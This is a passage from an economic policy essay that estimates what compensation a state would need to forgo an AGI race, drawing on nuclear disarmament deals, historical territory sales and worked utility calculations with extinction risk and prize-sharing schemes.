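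In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to attack. Libya's programme was so far from producing a bomb that keeping it might not have saved him, but other governments could reasonably conclude that the goodwill he gained by giving it up lasted less than eight years.

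### North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015

North Korea received the largest promise relative to its income. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium reactor and related plants and agreed to dismantle them later. In return, an international consortium was to build two power reactors worth about 4.6 billion dollars, a little over a fifth of the country's annual income by South Korean estimates. Until the reactors were ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, worth roughly 50 million dollars. The United States also promised to give a formal assurance that it would not threaten or attack the country with nuclear weapons.

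The oil usually arrived, though often late, but the consortium never finished the reactors. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil stopped. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Both sides had held back part of what they owed, so the agreed terms are weak evidence of what either would have accepted for full disarmament.

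Iran's 2015 deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited its nuclear programme instead of ending it. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 97 percent and agreed not to enrich above 3.67 percent, which is enough for power stations. A bomb normally needs about 90 percent. Most limits were to last 10 to 15 years. In return, Iran gained access to about 50 billion dollars of its own frozen money, roughly an eighth of its annual GDP, and could sell its oil more freely.

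But Iran's benefits were limited because many foreign banks and companies still feared the remaining US sanctions, according to *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (Laudati and Pesaran, 2021). President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

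The two countries began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. A June memorandum would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a waiver of sanctions, but not a permanent end to them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire.

In early November, media reported that a Qatari and Pakistani proposal would again limit enrichment to 3.67 percent. Iran denied that it was discussing its nuclear programme at all, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). The latest reports describe a deadlock. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock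 over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran will negotiate over the stockpile but won't send it abroad, and the head of its security council repeats that refusal in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it within two months. Iran may want more in return in 2026 for a limit it accepted in 2015, partly because it now has to allow for the chance that it will give up the uranium and lose the benefits anyway.

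The table compares the cases. Each share uses an estimate of the country's national income in about the year of the deal.

| Country | What it gave up | Money, fuel or assets | Share of a year's income | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 4,400 inherited warheads | About $1.5 billion | 3% | Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six bombs | None | 0% | Apartheid and sanctions ended |
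| South Korea, 1976 | Plutonium plant | None | 0% | US alliance continues |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Reactor | None | 0% | US arms sales continue, without a treaty |
| Libya, 2003 | Enrichment equipment, chemical weapons | $1.3 billion of its own assets | 4%, mostly offset | NATO helped overthrow Gaddafi in 2011 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, frozen | $4.6 billion in reactors promised; oil delivered | 22% promised; about 0.25% a year in oil | Deal collapsed in 2002; first test in 2006 |
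| Iran, 2015 | Most enrichment, for 10 to 15 years | About $50 billion of its own assets | 12% | US withdrew in 2018; attacks in 2025 and 2026 |

### What refusal has cost

When a government refuses to give up a programme, its refusal shows how much it is willing to lose to keep it. The best evidence concerns Iran. Several economists have estimated the cost of sanctions to its economy using the synthetic control method, which combines other countries into an artificial Iran, weighted to match the real Iran's economy before the sanctions. The gap that opens between the two afterwards is the estimated cost.

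*An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran* (2017) finds that the sanctions of 2011 to 2014 reduced Iran's real GDP by more than 17 percent. *Who is afraid of sanctions?* (Ghomi, 2022) estimates that the loss from the 2012 sanctions peaked at 19.1 percent, four years after they began.

Spruk (2026), in *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes*, measures Iran's losses from 2007, when it had sped up uranium enrichment but the harshest sanctions were still years away. He compares Iran's GDP with that of an artificial Iran made up of 39 percent Indonesia, 31 percent Jordan, 23 percent Vietnam and 7 percent Turkey. The two GDPs stayed within about 2 percent of each other between 1996 and 2006. He finds cumulative losses on the scale of a civil war, because investors had begun to avoid Iran before the sanctions forced them to.

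None of those four countries depends on oil exports as Iran does, which weakens the comparison. When oil prices fell in 2014, Iran's economy would have suffered more than Vietnam's or Jordan's even without a nuclear dispute, so the estimated cost of the confrontation may include some of that loss. Laudati and Pesaran also doubt that synthetic control suits Iran, because the country has been under some sanctions for decades and has no sanctions-free period to use for comparison.

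One study measures the intensity of sanctions on Iran from daily coverage in six newspapers and estimates how growth, inflation and the exchange rate respond. It suggests that without sanctions, Iran's economy could have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year instead of 3 percent, which over 30 years would have made it between a third and nearly four-fifths larger. But the model leaves around 83 percent of the variation in growth unexplained, and it can't separate the effects of sanctions from those of the corruption and mismanagement that sanctions encouraged.

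Despite these problems, a loss of 15 to 20 percent of GDP at the peak seems a reasonable estimate. A government with a gamma of 2 that would give up 17 percent of income to keep a programme would need 26 percent more income to part with it, by the method used earlier for defence budgets. This may not be Iran's price, though, because its leaders didn't know in advance how severe the sanctions would be, and they agreed to limits after about three years of the worst of them. They have never agreed to end enrichment, so their price for that was higher.

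The sanctions also hurt some Iranians more than others. Farzanegan estimates that Iran's middle class would have been about 11 percentage points larger without the post-2012 sanctions. Rulers who depend on a small group of insiders can bear such a loss more easily than voters would. But to preserve its nuclear option, Iran also gave up ordinary arms, which its rulers valued. According to *The Effects of International Sanctions on Military Spending of Iran* (2019), sanctions reduced military spending by about 119 dollars per person a year between 2013 and 2015, a cut equal to 54 percent of the 2012 level.

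North Korea publishes no national accounts, so South Korea's central bank estimates its output from intelligence reports and South Korean prices. By these estimates, the economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018, after the United Nations banned most of its exports, but the government kept its weapons. The loss was smaller than Iran's, partly because North Korea had much less trade to lose. But its people were already far poorer, and at a gamma above 1, the same percentage loss hurts a poor country more.

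Pakistan's nuclear programme cost it much less. In 1990 the United States stopped $564 million of aid for the following fiscal year, after the US president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, according to Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan*. That was a little over 1 percent of Pakistan's GDP. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) sets out estimates of the programme's annual cost that range from $800 million to $2.5 billion, or roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percent of GDP in 2011. The range is wide partly because some estimates include damage to health and the environment.

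In May 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, President Clinton tried to persuade Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to do the same. Sharif has since said that Clinton offered 5 billion dollars, about 8 percent of Pakistan's GDP. He has a political interest in making the offer sound large, but even a smaller one would be unusually direct evidence of what a state will refuse, because Pakistan turned it down within weeks of a rival's test. Pakistan refused even though independent experts expected sanctions to hurt it much more than India, according to a report at the time by the news agency IPS.

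The United States waived its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan (Carnegie Endowment, 2001). It had done the same in 1979, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. A government that expects sanctions to end when its help becomes useful will hold out for longer, so the income a state lost overstates what it had expected to lose.

### Territory: three sales and a long refusal

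States have also sold territory, and the United States was the buyer in the best-known sales. The table gives the prices in the dollars of the time.

| Territory | Price | Per square kilometre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 1803 | $15 million | $7 | France sold |
| Alaska, 1867 | $7.2 million | $5 | Russia sold |
| Danish West Indies, 1917 | $25 million | $72,000 | Denmark sold |
| Greenland, 1946 | $100 million | $46 | Denmark refused |

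France sold Louisiana and Russia sold Alaska when they expected to lose them. Napoleon had wanted Haiti as the base for an American empire, but his army had failed to retake it. He was also about to go to war with Britain, whose navy could have cut Louisiana off. France's share of the price equalled roughly a tenth of its government's yearly revenue. Russia had lost the Crimean War and couldn't have defended Alaska against the British in Canada. It accepted less than 3 percent of a year's revenue for the colony, whose fur trade was in decline.

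Denmark's sale of its Caribbean islands is more informative because Denmark and the United States negotiated over them several times. In 1902 Denmark's upper house rejected a price of 5 million dollars in a tied vote. In 1916 its government accepted 25 million, more than three times as much after inflation and probably 2 to 4 percent of Danish national income. The United States wanted the harbours to protect the Panama Canal, and its secretary of state had hinted that it might occupy the islands if Germany looked likely to take them. As part of the deal, the United States declared that it wouldn't object to Denmark extending its authority over all of Greenland, so Denmark gave up the islands partly to secure a territory it valued more.

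In 1946 the United States offered 100 million dollars in gold for Greenland, about 3 percent of Denmark's national income. Denmark refused, although the price was similar, relative to income, to that of the Caribbean islands. In 1951 it signed a defence agreement that gave the Americans bases but not sovereignty. When President Trump raised the idea of a purchase again in 2019, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it absurd.

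In January 2026 the White House said that Trump was considering ways to acquire Greenland, possibly including military force. American officials reportedly discussed paying each Greenlander between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars. Even the higher payment would have cost less than 6 billion dollars in total, a trivial amount for the United States. But in a poll a year earlier, only 6 percent of Greenlanders wanted to join the United States.

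The dispute over Greenland ended with another defence agreement, which Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, describes as the result of a months-long standoff. The White House's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026) amends and supplements the 1951 treaty. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *قاعدتان جديدتان و«القبة الذهبية».. الدنمارك تفتح جرينلاند أمام التوسع العسكري الأمريكي*, the United States may build at two new sites and install parts of its Golden Dome missile defence, and it gains a say over sensitive foreign investment. The agreement has no end date, and its defence obligations would continue if Greenland became independent, but Denmark keeps sovereignty.

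Trump claimed "permanent control over security" in Greenland, according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.* Greenland's parliament approved the security agreement with the U.S. in November by 16 to 0, with seven abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد أشهر من الضغوط... برلمان غرينلاند يصادق على اتفاق أمني مع ترمب*, and the Danish parliament has also approved it. The agreement reduced tension over Trump's calls for annexation, which may have been its main benefit for Denmark.

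Denmark and Greenland wouldn't sell sovereignty, but they conceded much of what the buyer said it needed for security. A state that refused to give up AGI might similarly agree to inspections or a limit on the size of its training runs. A buyer should therefore find out which part of the AGI gamble the state refuses to sell before concluding that it won't sell the rest at any price.

### Why sales of territory became rare

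Small sales continued after 1917. Finland sold a district with a hydroelectric site to the Soviet Union in 1947, and Oman sold the port of Gwadar to Pakistan in 1958. International law still allows countries to transfer land by treaty, but no government has sold a large inhabited territory for more than a century.

People who live in a territory now expect a say in whether it is sold. Louisiana's inhabitants had no say when France sold it to the United States. Denmark held a referendum in 1916 on selling the Danish West Indies but gave the islanders no official vote. Greenland's people have had a legal right to choose independence since 2009, so Denmark couldn't sell the island without their consent. A buyer now has to satisfy the residents as well as the government, and the residents may want something that money doesn't provide.

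Conquest has also become rarer since 1945. France and Russia sold cheaply because a stronger power might have taken the land for nothing. A government that feels secure in its borders has no reason to accept such a discount. Buyers, too, have less reason to offer much, because they can usually trade for a country's minerals and rent bases on its coast. The legal scholars Joseph Blocher and Mitu Gulati argued in *A Market for Sovereign Control* (2017) that sales could still benefit everyone if residents agreed to them. That may be true where residents dislike their present government, but Greenland is a poor candidate for such a sale.

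### Why these prices are too low

The governments that sold weapons or territory were mostly those that valued them least. Suppose nine states have minimum prices for giving up a weapon of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 percent of a year's income, and a buyer will pay each of them up to 5 percent. Three will sell, and if the buyer pays each only its minimum, the average price will be 2.3 percent. Historians would see three low prices and six countries that never negotiated, although the middle state's price is 16 percent, about seven times the average paid.

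Ukraine, South Africa and Libya all fit this pattern. Ukraine couldn't fully use its weapons, South Africa no longer needed its own, and Libya hadn't managed to build any. The United States and China lead the AGI race and expect a great deal from it, so they would probably be giving up much more. The refusals of Iran and Pakistan are a better guide to such states, although they show only that the offers weren't enough.

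Threats have also reduced what states accepted for giving up weapons. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya expected to be punished if they kept their programmes, so they accepted less than they would have wanted without the threats. Few countries could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China. The two could threaten each other, but each could also retaliate.

Security promises were often worth more than the cash, but their value depends on whether the state giving up its weapons believes them. Suppose a weapon lowers the chance of conquest by 10 percentage points, and an ally's guarantee would lower it by 12 points if the ally kept its word. If the government thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the ally will do so, the guarantee is worth 10.8 points, and the government can give up the weapon without any money. If its trust falls to 50 percent, the guarantee is worth only 6 points,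 and it needs compensation for the other 4. If independence is worth 7.5 years' income, as defence budgets implied it might be, those 4 points are worth 30 percent of a year's income, ten times what Ukraine received.

Governments negotiating today know what happened to Libya and Ukraine, and Iran has seen the other side abandon a deal. The terms states accepted in the 1990s are therefore out of date, even for countries in the same position as the states that accepted them. A state seeking a deal could restore some trust by paying in advance, or by stationing troops in the other country, as the United States does in South Korea. But the United States and China can't guarantee each other's security by placing troops on each other's soil, and no third country is strong enough to protect either.

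### A weapon that protects and a technology that enriches

A nuclear weapon protects its owner but costs money every year, while AGI might provide protection and also make its owner much richer. Suppose a government values a weapon's protection at 5 percent of national income a year and spends 1 percent on upkeep. It should accept 4 percent a year to give the weapon up. If a technology provided the same protection and also raised national income by 20 percent, the price of giving it up would be about 25 percent, before any allowance for diminishing returns. Disarmament deals are therefore some evidence of the security part of AGI's price, but almost no evidence of the part that comes from prosperity.

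In nuclear deals, the state giving up the military use of the technology could usually keep the economically useful part. Ukraine received fuel for its power stations, North Korea was to get new reactors, and Iran kept some uranium enrichment. Inspectors can tell power-station uranium from bomb uranium by measuring it. Nobody has found an equivalent measurement for AI, because a system that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them for an attacker. If negotiators could separate the two uses of AI, a state would want compensation only for giving up the military one, and the nuclear cases would be a much better guide to its price.

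Land is more like AGI than weapons are, because it can both protect and enrich its owner. But Russia sold Alaska before anyone knew how much gold and oil it contained, and would surely have asked for more if it had known. Governments deciding whether to give up AGI already expect it to be valuable, so they are unlikely to ask too little for it.

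## Computing the price, with a worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers for an invented state with a yearly income of 1. If the state races to build AGI, it has an even chance of winning, which raises its income to M, or losing, which lowers it to 0.8. If it signs an agreement that neither it nor its rival will race, its income stays at 1. The example leaves out ordinary growth and assumes that the resulting income is permanent.

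*Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (2016) writes the certainty equivalent as

U(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

where X is the gamble, E is the average and u⁻¹ turns the average utility back into an income. The price is the certainty equivalent minus the income the state has under the agreement.

When gamma is 2, utility is a constant minus 1/income. If M is 10, victory subtracts 0.1 from the constant and defeat subtracts 1.25 (1/0.8). The average is 0.675, and 1/0.675 is 1.48, so the state would accept a sure income of 1.48 in place of the race. The agreement already gives it 1, so its price is 0.48, or 48 percent of its yearly income.

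The table gives the certainty equivalent for larger prizes and other curves. Subtract 1 to get the price.

| Utility | M = 10 | M = 1,000 | M = 1 million | M without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.4 | 500.4 | 500,000.4 | no finite value |
| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 28 | 894 | no finite value |
| Gamma of 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gamma of 2 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Gamma of 3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

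For a state with a gamma of 2, the price is nearly the same whether AGI would make it ten times or a million times richer. An analyst who is confident about gamma therefore needs only a very rough estimate of the prize. The price is much more sensitive to gamma. With the prize fixed at 1,000, moving gamma from 1 to 2 cuts the price from 27 times the state's income to 0.6 times, and most official estimates of gamma lie in that range.

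### The chance of winning and the cost of losing

For any gamma other than 1, the certainty equivalent s satisfies

s^(1−γ) = p × M^(1−γ) + (1 − p) × l^(1−γ)

where p is the chance of winning and l is the income after losing. When gamma is above 1 and M grows without limit, only the term for defeat is left:

s = l × (1 − p)^(−1/(γ−1))

With l = 0.8, p = 0.5 and gamma = 2, this gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, the figure in the table.

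The formula is easier to understand in terms of headroom, the gap between the state's utility and its ceiling. Victory leaves no headroom because the prize is unlimited, and defeat leaves the headroom the state has at an income of l. Racing therefore leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − p of the headroom at l, and the sure income has to leave the same amount. At a gamma of 2, headroom is 1/income, so income has to double to halve it.

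The chance of winning matters a great deal, as the table shows for an unlimited prize.

| Chance of winning | Gamma of 1.4 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 253 | 8 | 2.5 |

A state with a gamma of 2 and a 90 percent chance of winning would want an income of 8, so its price is seven times its current income. Its utility has a fairly close ceiling, but the state is so likely to reach it by racing that only a very large payment would be worth as much. The same state would ask for nothing if its chance of winning were 20 percent or less.

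Governments will have to guess these odds, and rivals can both guess high. If two evenly matched states with a gamma of 2 each put their own chance at 75 percent, each will ask for 2.2 times its income, when the true odds would justify 0.6. Better information about the other side's progress might lower the price more cheaply than money could. (The curves also assume a government that dislikes risk. A leader who is close to losing office may like it, and would then ask for more than any curve here implies.)

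The certainty equivalent for an unlimited prize is proportional to l, the state's income if it loses, so a worse defeat lowers the price of joint restraint. Assume a gamma of 2 and even odds. If losing would halve the state's income instead of cutting it by a fifth, the race is worth the same as present income and the price is zero. If AGI spreads and doubles even the loser's income, the race is worth four times present income and the price is three times present income.

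If the state stops alone and its rival is then sure to win, the state's income falls to l, and any compensation is added to that lower income. With l at 0.8, the state would want 0.8 to stop alone and 0.6 to stop jointly. With l at 0.5, it would want 0.5 to stop alone and nothing to stop jointly. The difference between the two prices is always 1 − l, which is what the rival's restraint is worth to the state in income.

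### The bill in dollars

No one could pay an economy the size of the United States 60 percent of its yearly income, even though that price is far smaller than 500,000 times yearly income. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts 1 percent of American GDP at roughly 290 billion dollars, a round figure from a forum post that is good enough here. Sixty percent is then about 17 trillion dollars a year, or six times what the world spends on its armed forces. The rest of the world would have to pay about a fifth of its income every year for as long as the agreement lasted.

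At 3 percent interest, the same price paid as a lump sum would be 20 years' income. By comparison, Ukraine's entire settlement for giving up its warheads was worth about 3 percent of one year's income.

Other countries might be willing to pay a good deal to make AI less dangerous, but even if each spent 5 percent of its income on buying American restraint, the total would be about 4 trillion dollars, a quarter of the price. Jones calculates that spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified if the danger would arrive within two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Jones, using his model, recommends spending at least 1 percent of American GDP. Both of his figures are for safety measures, not payments to a foreign government.

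The same 60 percent would be affordable if the state were smaller. A country with a GDP of 500 billion dollars would want 300 billion a year, about a quarter of one percent of world output. Compensation could therefore work for a middle-sized country considering joining the race, even if it has no chance of working for the two leaders.

### Adding a chance that nobody survives

To include extinction, the example needs a utility function that values it. Jones's calibration, with death at zero and a year of life worth six years' consumption, gives

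u(c) = 7 − 1/c

when gamma is 2. Present income is then worth 6, losing the race is worth 5.75, and winning an unlimited prize is worth 7. If x is the chance that the race kills everyone, the race is worth

(1 − x) × (7 + 5.75)/2 = (1 − x) × 6.375

The agreement is worth 6. The gamble is worth the same when the risk is 5.9 percent. Above that risk, the state would give up the gamble without asking for anything in return, even though the prize has no limit. The next table shows the price at other levels of risk.

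| Chance of extinction | Sure income worth as much as the race | Price under mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | 60% of income |
| 1% | 1.45 | 45% |
| 2% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5% | 1.06 | 6% |
| 5.9% | 1.00 | nothing |
| 10% | 0.79 | the state would pay 21% |

For an economy the size of the United States, the first percentage point of risk lowers the price of giving up the gamble by more than 4 trillion dollars a year. Evidence that convinced a government of a small danger would therefore do more to persuade it to give up the gamble than any payment its rivals could afford.

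This cutoff depends only slightly on the prize. With M at 10 instead of unlimited, it is 5.1 percent. Gamma and the value of life matter much more. The cutoff is 16 percent at a gamma of 1.4 and 1.8 percent at a gamma of 3. If a year of life is worth only three years' consumption, as it might be in a poorer country, the ceiling falls to 4 and the cutoff rises to 11 percent.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar calculation for agreements that rely on AI chips able to prove how their owners have used them. They give the agreement a value of 1 and treat losing as no better than catastrophe, with a value of 0. A state then has no reason to cheat if

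value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1

The paper estimates that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that valued resources linearly, and close to 1 to a state that cared little about gaining more. It settles on 1.5. With that value and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds unless a cheater would have more than a 74 percent chance of winning. The paper warns that this limit is very sensitive to the value of winning, and it falls to 56 percent if that value is 2.

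In the worked example, unlimited wealth is worth 7/6 (about 1.17) times as much as the agreement, which is at the saturated end of Aarne and Petrie's range. By their formula, and with no risk of catastrophe, this state would keep the agreement unless it had more than an 86 percent chance of winning. In the worked example, the limit was 20 percent. The difference comes entirely from the value of losing, which is 0 in their model and 5.75 here. Aarne and Petrie admit that a value of 0 is unrealistic and that a less terrible defeat could make cheating more tempting, but they expect their basic conclusions to survive. Given the gap between 86 and 20 percent, the value of losing seems to deserve as much attention as the value of winning.

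They also point out that a state's level of risk isn't fixed. A state that was far ahead could use some of its lead to go more slowly and safely, which would make racing attractive again. The 5.9 percent cutoff also assumes a fixed level of risk, so it is most reliable for evenly matched rivals, who have no lead to use this way.

Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic worlds, and the example can also show which one a state is in. For the state with a gamma of 2 and an unlimited prize, C, their measure of catastrophe relative to the prize, is 5.75/1.25, or 4.6. This value puts evenly matched states in the Trust world, where each pauses if it expects the other to. A state with logarithmic utility is also in the Trust world when the prize, M, is 10, which gives a C of 2.3. When M is 1,000, C falls to 0.8 and the state is in the Preemption world, where both race. Every state in the first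 table with a gamma above 1 stays in the Trust world for all the prizes listed.

Under a temporary pause, a state postpones the gamble instead of giving it up, which changes how the price is calculated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports simulations in which the chance of global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and continue safety research. If the pause leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving, whoever wins, from 20 to 73 percent. Because the prize is still available afterwards, every state would then want the pause, whatever its gamma, unless the delay was very harmful.

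In the same simulations, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months gets nearly as much safety, with a 29 percent chance of catastrophe, but after that its follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer. At 24 months, the risk falls to 7 percent if the danger ends for everyone once the first country gets through it, but it is 79 percent if the second country must still go through its own dangerous period. A government would need to know which assumption is right before it could calculate what the second year of a pause is worth.

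### Losses that money can't offset

So far the agreement has cost the state nothing but the prize. It might also make the state less safe, for instance because the rival could cheat and then attack. Suppose the state was certain to survive before, and the agreement lowers its chance of surviving as a state by d. If the end of the state is as bad as extinction, the income c that makes up for this satisfies

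(1 − d) × (7 − 1/c) = 6

For a loss of 5 percentage points, c is 1.46, so income has to rise by 46 percent. For a loss of 10 points, income has to triple. For a loss of one in seven, or 14.3 points, utility would have to reach its ceiling of 7, and no income is high enough for that.

The limit arises because money can add only so much to the state's utility. If an agreement would reduce utility by more than that, no payment could compensate the state, however rich the buyer. The table gives the required rise in income for other values of gamma, with the same value of life.

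| Points of survival lost | Logarithmic | Gamma of 1.4 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 37% | 40% | 46% | 65% |
| 10 | 95% | 117% | 200% | no sum |
| 20 | 348% | 888% | no sum | no sum |
| *Largest loss money can offset* | *no limit* | *29.4* | *14.3* | *7.7* |

This reverses the order in the first table. The state with a gamma of 3 was the cheapest to compensate for a lost prize, but it is the most expensive to compensate for lost security. Saturation lowers the value of both the prize and the payment, because both consist of income.

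Small losses of security cost roughly 6 percent of income per point on every curve. An agreement with good inspections would put only a point or two of security at risk, so its price would depend little on the estimate of gamma.

Treating the end of the state as no better than extinction is extreme, since most people in a conquered country usually live. If conquest is only as bad as losing three-quarters of present income, it takes a 19 percent rise in income to offset a 5-point loss in the state's chance of survival and a 50 percent rise to offset a 10-point loss. Money can offset a loss of up to 25 points. A government might rate its own end as much worse than its citizens would.

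The example also started from perfect safety. Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, reviews models in which a person trades lifetime consumption against the chance of surviving. In the simplest one, expected utility is the chance of survival P multiplied by the utility of consumption C, and the value of a small change in that chance is

U(C) / (P × U′(C))

As P approaches zero, this value becomes infinite, because money is no use to someone who won't live to spend it, and the model leaves out any wish to provide for heirs. The invented state follows the same pattern. If it started with a 50 percent chance of survival instead of 100, its income would have to triple to offset a 5-point loss, and no amount of money could offset a loss of more than 7 points. An endangered state would thus want more money for each point of security it gave up, and there would be a smaller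 limit on the loss that money could offset.

The next calculation puts catastrophe and conquest together. Suppose the race carries a 2 percent risk of extinction, and a state that loses has a 10 percent chance of ceasing to exist. Racing is then worth

0.98 × (7 + 0.9 × 5.75)/2 = 5.97

That is slightly less than the agreement's value of 6, so the state would give up 3 percent of its income for joint restraint. If it stops alone, its rival is sure to win, and the 2 percent risk of extinction remains. The state would then have an income of 0.8 and face the danger of conquest, and it would need an income of 4.2 to be as well off as if it had raced. The price of stopping alone is therefore 3.4 times its present income. For an economy the size of the United States, that is about 100 trillion dollars a year, nearly as much as the whole world produces.

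### Paying in safety or in years of life

Since money loses its value near the ceiling, a buyer should look for benefits that don't. In the example, an agreement that lowered security by 10 points required income to triple in compensation. If inspections or military guarantees restored 8 of those points, the remaining 2 would require income to rise by only 14 percent. For an economy the size of America's, this would save the buyer about 54 trillion dollars a year. Both the original price and the saving are implausibly large, but 14 percent is close to what Iran received, in its own frozen assets, for limiting its nuclear programme.

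The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life either, as Jones found. Ignoring discounting, a treaty that made lives 10 percent longer would raise the state's utility from 6 to 6.6. To match that with money, the buyer would have to multiply the state's income by 2.5. No amount of income would match an increase in lifespan of more than one-sixth. For people with 40 years left, one-sixth is about seven years. A joint medical programme is far from certain to deliver that, but even a one-in-four chance of it would be worth as much as a third more income for everyone.

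A buyer who calculates a payment in utility can easily underestimate it unless they convert it to income. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to bring the leader into an agreement. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, then cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement is worth 1, so the concession has to make the agreement 8 percent better. On the curve used here, 8 percent more utility takes 92 percent more income. Even unlimited wealth reaches only 1.17 on this curve, so the rest of the 1.5 must come from something else, such as security or rank. The laggard would probably give up less by offering a concession of that kind than by paying in income.

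### Splitting the prize

A fixed payment has to come out of today's economy, but a share of AGI's proceeds would come out of a much larger one. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with a deal between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources. One of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility and think they are equally likely to win.

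The base-10 logarithms of 10,000 and 1 are 4 and 0. Their average is 2, so the gamble is worth 10², or 100 units, to each country. An equal split would give each 5,000, fifty times as much. Together, the two countries would need only a little over 200 units to prefer a deal, leaving almost 9,800 to divide between them.

If neither state builds AGI, each instead keeps its 10 units. A state with logarithmic utility would want 90 more to accept the ban, nine times what it already has, and nobody could provide that without AGI. A state with a gamma of 2 would value the gamble at only 2 units, so it would accept the ban without compensation. A treaty to share AGI may therefore be possible for a government whose gamma is close to 1 when a treaty to ban it is not.

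The gains from a deal shrink as one side pulls ahead. If p is the American chance of winning, the race is worth 10^(4p) to the United States and 10^(4(1−p)) to China.

| American chance of winning | Worth to the United States | Worth to China | Left over for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

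Both countries prefer an equal split to the race as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but the stronger side will insist on more than half. At a 99 percent chance, the United States would want at least 91 percent of everything.

Forethought argues from this that rivals should make such deals early. Suppose the odds are even now, but in a year one side, equally likely to be either, will have a 90 percent chance of winning. Whichever side it is, waiting will reduce the gains from 9,800 units to 6,016. A side that is already ahead may still want to wait for a better position, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now. The argument assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would want 6,310 units, and there wouldn't be enough for both.

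The case for an equal split also depends on the curvature of utility. *Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* shows that when everyone in a pool has the same strictly concave utility, dividing the total equally is the only optimal way to share the risk. States with linear utility gain nothing from the split itself, because half the prize for certain is worth the same to them as an even chance of all of it. Sharing can still help them by removing the reason to deploy first, as in Tan's model. Tan suggests doing this with a windfall clause, a treaty term that redistributes AGI's profits.

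The winner may not hand over the share it promised. In Forethought's example, suppose a state thinks there is a chance r that the winner keeps everything and leaves the state with 1 unit. The deal is then worth (1 − r) × 3.7 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2 for the race, so the state should sign if r is below 46 percent. This is a surprisingly low standard of trust, because a state with logarithmic utility gains little from turning half of everything into all of it. A state with linear utility would refuse at almost any risk of betrayal.

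Forethought considers several ways to enforce a split. The rivals could grow in step, so that neither could win in a single move and each could retaliate against small violations. They could hand enforcement to AI systems that would punish even their own side, or jointly build an independent force. They could also limit the deal to 20 years or so and then renegotiate, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But growing in step works only if each can see what the other is doing, and a country might be able to gather the decisive technology in secret. A deal with an end date may also set off a race for the strongest position when it expires. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though it is more hopeful than not. It thinks sharing deals between major powers are the most promising early agreements and also the hardest to achieve.

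### Common errors and how to spot them

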